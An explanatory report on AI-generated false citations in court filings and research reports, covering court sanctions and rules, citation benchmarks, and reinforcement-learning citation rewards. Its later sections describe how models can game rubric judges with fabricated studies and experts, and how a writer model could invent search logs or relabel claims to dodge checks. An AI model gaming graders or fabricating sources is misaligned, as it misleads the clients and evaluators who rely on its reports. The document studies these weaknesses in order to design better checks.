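Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions from around the world in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated false material and gave the matter more than a passing mention. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions as exceptions when nobody confirmed the use of AI. The collection had 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and, according to Hobbs and Hinson, 2,292 from more than 40 countries by November.

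Charlotin sorts the false material into types, and one decision can involve several. An early 2026 copy of Charlotin's list includes 50 decisions dated from 9 to 23 January:

| Type | What it means | Decisions (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case or exhibit does not exist | 47 |
| Misrepresented | A real source, wrongly described | 17 |
| False quotation | Words that the source does not contain | 10 |
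| Outdated | A case that a later court overturned | 2 |

Only three of the 50 decisions involved no fabricated source. This probably reflects what courts notice more than what AI tools get wrong. In the audits of AI reports, real pages that didn't support the claim were far more common than invented ones. A judge can discover a fabricated case with one search, but has to read a real case to find that a brief misdescribes it.

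People without a lawyer filed the false material in 28 of these cases, and lawyers, including one prosecutor, filed it in the other 22. Twenty-one decisions ended in a warning, and 16 of those warnings went to people without a lawyer. Only five decisions led to a fine or an order to pay costs.

Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, counted the US decisions involving a lawyer in Charlotin's data for its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The yearly total rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and reached 361 by 10 October 2026, a pace that would bring 2026 to about 465. The three years add up to 582, which fits the company's figure of about 587 for the whole database. The company counted another 885 US decisions involving people who represented themselves.

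Charlotin's total is best read as a minimum. A false citation gets into the database only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds the decision. A judge can also ignore a suspicious citation and rule on other grounds. In one of the January cases, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the brief contained invented material, and Charlotin's software then found at least two examples. When his total was 206, he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

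The total includes a small share of decisions where the use of AI was never confirmed, which may make it too high. Some cases also appear more than once, since one lawsuit can produce several decisions. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, uses a looser rule and reached 100 cases by counting suspected ones along with confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

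Charlotin's database also can't give a rate of false citations. It includes only failures that courts have written about, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many citations courts receive in a year. The audits of scientific papers could report a rate because they searched a whole collection of papers. So a client can't use Charlotin's total to estimate how likely a given brief is to contain a false case.

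### Who noticed, and how

In several recent cases, someone discovered false citations when they could not find a cited case. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, could not find seven of the authorities cited by a party named Amarsingh and also found an invented quotation. In Delaware, the court also discovered the false authorities itself, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

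Opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to check citations, but courts don't always act quickly on the problems those lawyers report. According to Vaquill AI's summary of the March 2026 opinion in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, a brief contained at least 15 invented cases and nine invented quotations. The other side pointed this out in April 2025, but the lawyer ignored it in his reply brief and addressed it only in November, when judges questioned him in court. They fined him $10,000.

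Relying on opposing lawyers to catch false citations also fails when both sides make the same mistake. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers for both the plaintiff and the city filed briefs that cited invented cases. In June 2026 the judge barred one lawyer from each side from appearing in the district for two years. The judge also disqualified and fined two local lawyers who had neither written nor reviewed the filings.

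In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, in which a court-appointed lawyer had filed two briefs produced by a legal research tool with AI features. Every case cited was real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the courts had decided. Searching for the cases would not have been enough to catch these errors. The lawyer had relied on "staff" to supervise the tool. The judges credited his prompt and candid answers, but refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

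In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a more extreme example decided in California in September 2025, most of the cited cases existed, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said that he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and then run them through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing. The checking tools were also language models, and they either missed the false quotations or added some.

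Removing a false citation does not repair the claim that depended on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted 15 invented cases and a number of invented quotations from their briefs but kept the legal statements that had cited them. The judge called this a "coverup". He set a penalty of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each authority with invented quotations. With the other side's fees, the total came to $110,204.38. Deloitte did something similar when it replaced the invented Crawford book with a real chapter in all six footnotes. Replacement citations can also be false. In June 2026, Mike Masnick described a case in which lawyers caught citing invented cases filed a corrected brief that cited more of them.

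Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Deloitte's client similarly stood by the substance of the corrected report.

### Legal research tools that search real cases

Legal publishers sell AI tools that look up decisions in a case database before they answer, which only partly prevents the kind of invention that caught Schwartz out. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in a 2025 article, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives their result as a hallucination rate of 17% to 33%, depending on the tool. The tools they tested are old by 2026 standards, and current versions may not fail as often.

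A newer measurement, though not of legal work, suggests that the problem persists. Vectara, an AI company, tests how often models add unsupported statements when summarising a supplied document. On its October 2026 leaderboard, which Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so 6.5% to 19.2% of the time. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. Newer models may write fuller summaries, which leaves more room for error.

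A few court decisions, including *Farris*, involve false citations from commercial legal products. In *Gharavi v. Google*, from January 2026, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that does not exist. The judge found that the citation came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and refused to sanction the lawyer because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith. That seems fair to the lawyer, who had used a reputable source, but a court reader still could not have found the Wisconsin case, just as with *Varghese*.

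### Signatures, certificates and the 2026 rules

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel fined Schwartz and LoDuca under this rule. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning that it is invented can break the rule again.

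Since then, many judges have added requirements. Yeary (2026) collects several, including one from a federal judge in Texas that requires a person to check any AI-drafted language against printed reporters or traditional legal databases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* goes further, requiring every filing to state whether AI helped write it and everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a party objected that an order, apparently this one, was legislating from the bench, and the judge found the objections meritless.

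The rules differ in when they apply and in what the signer promises:

| Rule | Which filings | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | All | The legal arguments have a basis, after a reasonable inquiry |
| Colorado judge's order | All, with a statement on AI use | A person reviewed any AI-drafted language, and the cited cases are not fictitious |
| Shawnee County, Kansas | Those with AI-drafted content | Someone checked that content by reliable means |
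| Florida, from June 2026 | All | The cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate |
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Those prepared with AI | A person verified every cited authority and quotation |

Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also requires a first-page notice on documents that contain AI-generated material. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify AI-produced citations independently and threaten sanctions that can end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

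Florida chose a single rule for the whole state. Several local courts had adopted their own AI certificates, and the supreme court described the result as a patchwork. Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), issued on 28 May, amended the existing rule on signatures so that each signer represents that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited." The rule also covers people without lawyers, and penalties for a violation range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require their own AI disclosures or certificates.

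The Florida rule does not mention AI, so it applies equally to a case invented by a clerk and one invented by a chatbot. Its requirement that there be good grounds for the document applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new promise that the authorities exist has no such qualification. It is less clear whether a case is "accurately cited" when the citation is correct but the brief misdescribes the decision, as in *Farris*. A judge could read the phrase either way, or rely on the requirement of good grounds.

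The Tenth Circuit opened its proposal for public comment on 18 September 2026 and published the final rules on 20 November (Tenth Circuit, *FRAP and Local Rules*). As penalties, the judges can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, decide or dismiss the appeal, impose a fine, or make the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

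The court had been punishing such filings without the rule. That December, the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected one appeal on its merits and added that it would also dismiss the appeal as a sanction for misuse of AI. In March, the Tenth Circuit (2026) warned another litigant, Biglow, about apparent AI misuse in a reply brief and several motions. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings they had not checked, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

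The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate about AI use in filings but dropped the idea in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* quotes the draft, under which filers would have certified either that they had not used AI or that they had reviewed everything it generated. Lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, and a later case gives them some support. In February 2026, the court used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for a brief with 16 invented quotations.

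### Whether a certificate checks anything

A clerk can accept a certificate without opening any of the cited cases, so it is a format-level check with the same weakness as a rule that every claim must have a footnote. LoDuca's brief carried a declaration under penalty of perjury, though he had read none of the cases. A language model can also write a statement that sources were checked, as one did in the OPPO team's example of supposedly "cross-verified" references.

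The argument for certificates is that they make a named person responsible. Without one, a lawyer can blame an assistant, a colleague or the software. The lawyer in *Farris* had left the checking to staff, and the local lawyers in *Withers* had not reviewed the filings at all. The Colorado order rules out some of these excuses by requiring everyone who helped with drafting to sign.

A certificate can also make it easier to prove bad faith. When a judge raises sanctions without a request from the other side, the appeals court above Castel's requires proof that the lawyer acted in bad faith. Castel noted that that court had mostly found bad faith in false statements of fact and much less often in weak legal arguments. A lawyer who certifies that they checked the cases, but didn't, has made a false statement of fact. Castel reasoned similarly about LoDuca, who had sworn to the truth of the April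 affidavit "with no basis for doing so".

A lawyer's ordinary signature on a filing already gives judges most of what AI orders provide. In *In re Nwaubani*, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit publicly admonished a lawyer who denied using AI. The court did not decide whether he had used it, and held that citing nonexistent cases breaks the professional conduct rules however the cases came about. Magistrate Judge Fuentes withdrew his AI order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

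So the extra benefit of a certificate is probably mainly as a reminder, which may matter most to people without lawyers. They account for about three-fifths of the US decisions in Charlotin's database, and many have presumably never heard of Rule 11. A short statement that they must look up every case is useful to them even if no one else reads the certificate they sign.

Certificates that apply only when a filer has used AI can also miss filers who don't realise they have used it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. A lawyer who thinks of that as an ordinary web search might honestly certify that no AI was involved. Florida's rule avoids this problem because the promise it requires covers every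 authority, whatever its origin.

Neither Florida's text nor the published accounts of the Tenth Circuit's rule mention links to the cited cases or copies of them. Castel's order for copies forced LoDuca to admit that one case could not be found. In *Park v. Kim*, a later New York appeal, the court ordered a lawyer to produce a case that ChatGPT had suggested, and she could not. But six of the eight decisions that LoDuca filed came from ChatGPT, so a copy from the filer proves little unless the reader can compare it with an official record. A link to a court's own website would be harder to fake, but it would still have to lead to the right case, and someone would still have to read that case.

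Whatever the filer promises, the threat of a sanction works only if someone checks at least some filings afterwards. In court, opposing parties and judges do this. Some courts also refuse bad filings. Under *Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Pleadings and Motions Submitted to the Court* (2026), the policy of Thornton Municipal Court in Colorado, the court will reject an apparently AI-generated document with wrong citations or misrepresented holdings. The computational linguistics conference ACL has also rejected papers over nonexistent references.

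### Why the rising counts do not settle the matter

Some judges have concluded that existing penalties are too weak. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, writing that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". US decisions involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by October 2026, which seems to support the judges' view, though several other things could also explain the increase.

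Use of AI has probably grown a great deal. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs in 2026 as in 2025, and the count rose at only about two and a quarter times the earlier pace, each of those briefs would be less likely to contain a false case. Judges and opponents also know what to look for now, and may catch false citations they would have missed in 2024. Charlotin's database has also become better known, and several of the January entries credit outside contributors.

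The decisions also lag behind the filings. The court had the *Doiban* brief by April 2025 but did not issue its decision until March 2026. Many of the 2026 decisions therefore concern briefs filed before the newest rules. Florida's amendment took effect on 15 June 2026, and the Tenth Circuit's rule will not apply until January 2027, so neither can have had much effect on the current totals.

There is also some disagreement over whether the problem is still growing. Henderson reported in late November, without giving figures, that Charlotin had found a worldwide decrease in such cases this year, which he attributed to greater awareness and better models. That is hard to reconcile with the growth of Charlotin's own database from 912 decisions early in the year to 2,292 in November. He may be comparing recent months with an earlier peak, or some of the decisions added to the database may be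 older. Even if the number of cases is falling, better models could be the cause, and the rules might have had little effect.

A proper test of whether these rules reduce false citations would start with a random sample of filings and look up every citation in them. Florida is convenient for this because its new rule took effect in every court in the state on the same day. Researchers could compare Florida briefs from before and after that date with briefs from a neighbouring state that has no such rule. The difference might be small, since several Florida courts had already required certificates before the new rule.

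## Wording and scoring a citation requirement

Courts have had to decide what a signer must promise, and a client who commissions a report similarly has to decide what its citation rule requires. The same report can pass or fail depending on how the client worded that rule.

### One report under seven rules

Consider an invented example, a report on whether free bus travel for teenagers improves school attendance. It makes 20 claims that need a source. Two have no citation, and the other 18 have one each:

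- One link is dead.
- Two links open pages about something else.
- Six open pages on the right subject that don't contain the claim. One is a council transport strategy, cited for a 4% rise in attendance that it never mentions.
- Three open news stories that do contain the claim, but the claim comes from a study the report doesn't cite.
- Six open the study, dataset or official decision itself, which supports the claim.

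| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The report has at least 15 citations | 18 | Pass |
| Every claim has a citation | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| The links open | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| The cited pages are on topic | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| The cited pages support their claims (citation precision) | 9 of 18 | 50% |
| The claims have a supporting source (citation recall) | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| The claims have a supporting primary source | 6 of 20 | 30% |

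With a pass mark of 80%, a client would accept this report under any of the first four rules and reject it under any of the last three. The first four also take the least work to apply, since nobody has to compare a claim with a source.

The rules also encourage different repairs. Under the third rule, replacing the dead link with any live one raises the score to 100%. Deleting the nine bad citations raises precision but not recall, whereas deleting the eleven unsupported claims raises both to 100%. The remaining nine-claim report would be honest, but it might leave out what the client most wanted to know, so a citation rule needs separate criteria for what the report must cover.

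### Accuracy and quantity in a benchmark

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports two citation scores, citation accuracy and effective citations. The benchmark has 100 research tasks, and Rao and colleagues took many of their dead links from reports written for it. An LLM judge pairs each statement in a report with the link it cites. If several statements give the same fact from the same link, the judge keeps only one. Software then fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, which is citation precision. Effective citations is the average number of passing pairs per report.

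The first two columns below are the published results for four deep research tools from 2025. The third is a rough calculation from them.

| Tool | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81% | 111 | about 25 |
| OpenAI | 78% | 41 | about 12 |
| Perplexity | 90% | 31 | about 3 |
| Grok | 84% | 8 | about 2 |

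Google's tool gave more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, and about seven times as many unsupported ones. A client with time to check the citations might prefer Google's report, while one who can't check them might prefer Perplexity's. The bus report would score 50% for accuracy and 9 for effective citations.

Neither measure counts claims without a citation, so the two uncited claims in the bus report do not lower its scores. Copies of a source can also inflate the count of effective citations. The judge merges repeated facts only when they share a link, so one fact cited to five reprints of a news agency story counts five times.

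### What training rewards pay for

A client's rule affects one report, but a developer's can affect every report the model writes. Developers use similar rules to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, and this training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports. The main reward comes from rubrics about each report's content. A separate citation reward runs from 0 to 1:

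citation reward = 0.6 × *S* + 0.4 × *M*

*M* is the share of citation markers that resolve, meaning that they point to a passage the system actually retrieved. *S* is the average score for support over all the claims in the report. For each claim with a citation, an LLM judge gives two marks. The support mark *s* is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The relevance mark *t* is 1 if the cited passage is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The two combine in the F1 formula:

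claim score = 2*st* / (*s* + *t*), or 0 if both marks are 0

Shao and colleagues call the support mark "recall" and the relevance mark "precision", but citation recall and citation precision mean something different elsewhere. An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation and 0 if the judge thinks it needs one.

Suppose a report cites a source for every claim and every marker resolves, but no passage supports its claim. Then *S* is 0, *M* is 1, and the reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the same claims all needed sources and had no citations, the reward would be 0. Real reports also contain sentences that need no source, which raise *S*. If a third of the sentences needed no source, *S* would be one-third and the reward for the unsupported report would be 0.6. If a link that opens counts as a marker that resolves, the reward for the bus report would be 0.6 × 0.45 +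 0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.65.

A pass mark of 0.4 would be useless to a client. The 0.4 does less harm in training, because the method compares eight reports the model writes for the same question and reinforces the better ones. If all the markers in all eight resolve, they all receive the 0.4, and only support distinguishes them. The marker term mainly trains the model not to invent source identifiers.

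The scoring of missing citations is a bigger worry. A claim that needs a source scores 0 whether it has no citation or one that doesn't support it, and 0.67 if the cited passage partly supports it. Once the model has made a claim, attaching a retrieved passage therefore can't lower the score and may raise it. Dropping the claim can also raise the average, but the reward gives the model no incentive to state that it found no source.

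Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after 650 of 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving and the judging slowed training. They turned it back on for the last 650 steps because citation performance had dropped. In a separate comparison, training with and without the citation reward gave similar results on the benchmarks. A client therefore can't safely infer from a tool's good overall scores that its citations are reliable, although one training run is limited evidence.

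The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* keeps the 0.6 and 0.4 but replaces *M* with a longer formula:

*M* = *v* × *m* × (0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*)

Here *v* is the share of markers that resolve, and *m* is the share of cited claims long enough to be meaningful, at least about four words and 18 characters. *d* measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report, and *n* is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. Including *m* and *d* makes it harder to earn credit by attaching markers to single words or crowding them into one paragraph. Including *n* brings back a small minimum count, since a report with three sources loses a tenth of *M* compared with one that has six, whatever the sources contain.

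A report whose citations support none of its claims still earns 0.4 of the citation reward if at least six sources resolve and the citations are perfectly spread. The citation reward is 20% of the total, so this adds 0.08 out of 1. *Dr.Credit* uses the same 0.4 to 0.6 split, but its citation reward is 15% of the total, so full marks for resolving sources add 0.06.

The judge's instructions matter as much as the weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a claim as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the passage, and as partly supported if more than half does and a small portion is missing from the passage or contradicts it. A sentence with one wrong figure could therefore score 0.67, or 1 from a lenient judge, even though the citation fails a client who plans to use that figure.

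### Graders that reward invented authorities

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an answer can fool an LLM judge that follows a rubric. For each criterion, one model wrote answers meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. One of its six strategies was to cite fake statistics, invented studies and nonexistent experts. A second model scored the answers. A third, which did not see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer deserved its score or was gaming the rubric. The third model's instructions list nine warning signs, starting with "fabricated citations or authorities".

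With rubrics the researchers derived from people's preferences between answers, 46.4% of the attempts fooled the judge. Roy and colleagues found that vaguer rubrics, with criteria such as helpfulness, were harder to exploit. They argue that a precise criterion gives the attacker something to imitate. If a criterion requires evidence for every claim, the attacker can write an answer that has citations and technical vocabulary but no evidence. A client who replaces "well sourced" with "cites evidence for each claim" makes the rule clearer but may also make it easier to fake.

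They then rewrote the criteria using a fixed set of edits. One edit caps the score if the answer contains a verifiably false claim. Another lists things that don't count, such as citing paper titles without discussing what the papers found. Attempts to fool the rewritten rubrics succeeded less often, but still worked 36.0% of the time. Different judges agreed with each other nearly as much as before. These rates cover all kinds of criteria, and nobody has measured the rate for citation criteria alone.

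The model used to detect gaming also had a weakness. Its instructions allowed an answer to pass as genuine if its citations were "real or plausible", and it was given only the question, the criterion, the answer and a reference answer. Without access to the cited sources, it could miss a convincing fabricated study. Three people labelled 42 of the answers, and the model caught 16 of the 19 they considered gaming and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 23.

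Roy and colleagues also value criteria that a judge can apply using only the question, the answer and any material supplied with them. This is sensible for writing style, but for citations it favours rules about form unless the client also supplies the cited pages.

### Choosing the rules

A minimum number of citations is easy to enforce, and it protects a client from a long report based on two web pages. But the bus report meets the minimum even though half its citations are bad. A Reddit thread also counts as much toward the minimum as a clinical trial. Of the three newer models that Rao and colleagues ran, GPT-5.1 gave the most links, and 18.2% of them led to Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other two. A client who worries about thin sourcing can instead list the kinds of claim that need a source, so that the number of citations depends on the number of those claims.

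Requiring a supporting quotation with its page or paragraph number makes it much faster to check whether a source supports a claim, because a program can search the document for the quotation and a person can go straight to the passage. It also makes some fabrications easier to catch, as the paragraph numbers did for the false quotation in the Deloitte report. Recent tools can meet this requirement when they have the documents, since Codex and Claude Code copied quotations from the weather articles word for word.

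An exact quotation can still be irrelevant to the sentence it is cited for, or the next paragraph of the source may qualify it. Some findings appear only in a table or chart and have no sentence to quote, so a rule that requires quotations should also accept a table row. Shao and colleagues mention that a model can copy retrieved text word for word to improve its citation score. Such copying is easier to notice when the quotations are in a table at the end and the argument is in the writer's own words.

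Permission to write "no source found" gives the writer an honest way to meet the requirement when there is nothing to cite. In Naboulsi's experiment, similar permission reduced fabrication, but it also reduced citing overall. Writing the phrase is also easier than finding a source, so a client can ask for the searches the writer tried and refuse to accept the phrase beneath a recommendation. A claim marked "no source found" should lower the recall score but not count as a false citation.

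Most scoring rules give credit for good citations and nothing for bad ones, so a writer who is unsure loses nothing by guessing. A penalty for false citations makes guessing risky. Suppose a supported citation earns 1 point, "no source found" earns 0 and a false citation loses *p* points. Citing then raises the expected score only if the writer's chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 1, the bus report scores 9 − 9 = 0. If the writer had marked the other eleven claims "no source found", it would have scored 9. The Oregon judge in *Couvrette* imposed a similar penalty when he charged $500 for each invented case.

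Penalties need an accurate judge. GPT-6 Astra rejected 26.6% of the good citations in Do Rosario and Atef's test. If it scored citations with a penalty of 3, a good citation would earn 0.734 × 1 − 0.266 × 3, or about −0.06 points on average. A writer with only good citations would then score higher by writing "no source found" everywhere. With that judge, any penalty above about 2.8 has this effect, so a person should confirm each failure before the client applies a penalty. Heavy penalties may also lead writers to stick to safe, well-known claims.

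A rule that names acceptable kinds of source rejects the three news stories in the bus report, which every other rule accepts. The right kind of source depends on the claim, so the rule has to match sources to claims, and such a rule takes longer to write and check than a single list for the whole report. It also has to allow for documents the writer can't open, or the writer may cite an original study after reading only a news story about it.

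### An example requirement

A client could combine these rules as follows for a report with about a hundred citations:

> 1. Give a source for every figure, date, quotation, research finding and legal statement, and for every claim about what a named person or organisation said or did. Label your own inferences. There is no minimum number of sources.
> 2. Put each citation directly after the sentence it supports. If a sentence needs two sources, make clear which part each one supports.
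> 3. Cite only documents you have opened. In a table at the end, give each citation's full reference, a link or identifier, the exact words that support the claim, and their page, paragraph or table row.
> 4. For a study's result, cite the study. For a court's decision, cite the judgment. For a statistic, cite the body that collected it. For the overall state of the evidence, cite a systematic review or official guideline. If you can't open the right document, cite the one you read and mark it "secondary". Sources that took a claim from the same place count as one source.
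> 5. If you find no source, write "no source found" after the claim and list the searches you tried. No recommendation may depend on such a claim.
> 6. Our reader will check every citation that a recommendation depends on, and 30 others chosen at random. A citation fails if the document doesn't exist, if the quoted words aren't in it, or if they don't support the whole claim. If a recommendation depends on a failed citation, or more than two of the 30 fail, you must recheck every citation before we accept the report.
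> 7. To correct a failed citation, find a source that supports the claim, mark the claim "no source found" or remove the claim. Don't delete the citation and leave the claim unmarked.

Nobody has tested this combination. The limit of two failures in a sample of 30 is a compromise. If 5% of a long report's citations were bad, the client would send it back about one time in five. A report with 10% bad citations would still pass about two times in five, and one with 20%, which is about the rate for the best tools in the audits, would pass less than 5% of the time. Allowing no failures would make bad reports less likely to pass, but the client would then send back most reports with only 5% bad citations.

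Even a careful reader would miss some failures. They would accept an accurate quotation from a mistaken source, and they would accept the older evidence on ADHD medications unless they knew of the newer studies.

The writer can also get around some of the rules. It can label a factual claim as an inference, so that it needs no source, or add many easy, well-sourced claims, so that the random sample is less likely to include a bad one. A model can also invent the list of searches in rule 5. The client can detect this only by asking for the tool's own record of its searches or by rerunning a few of them.
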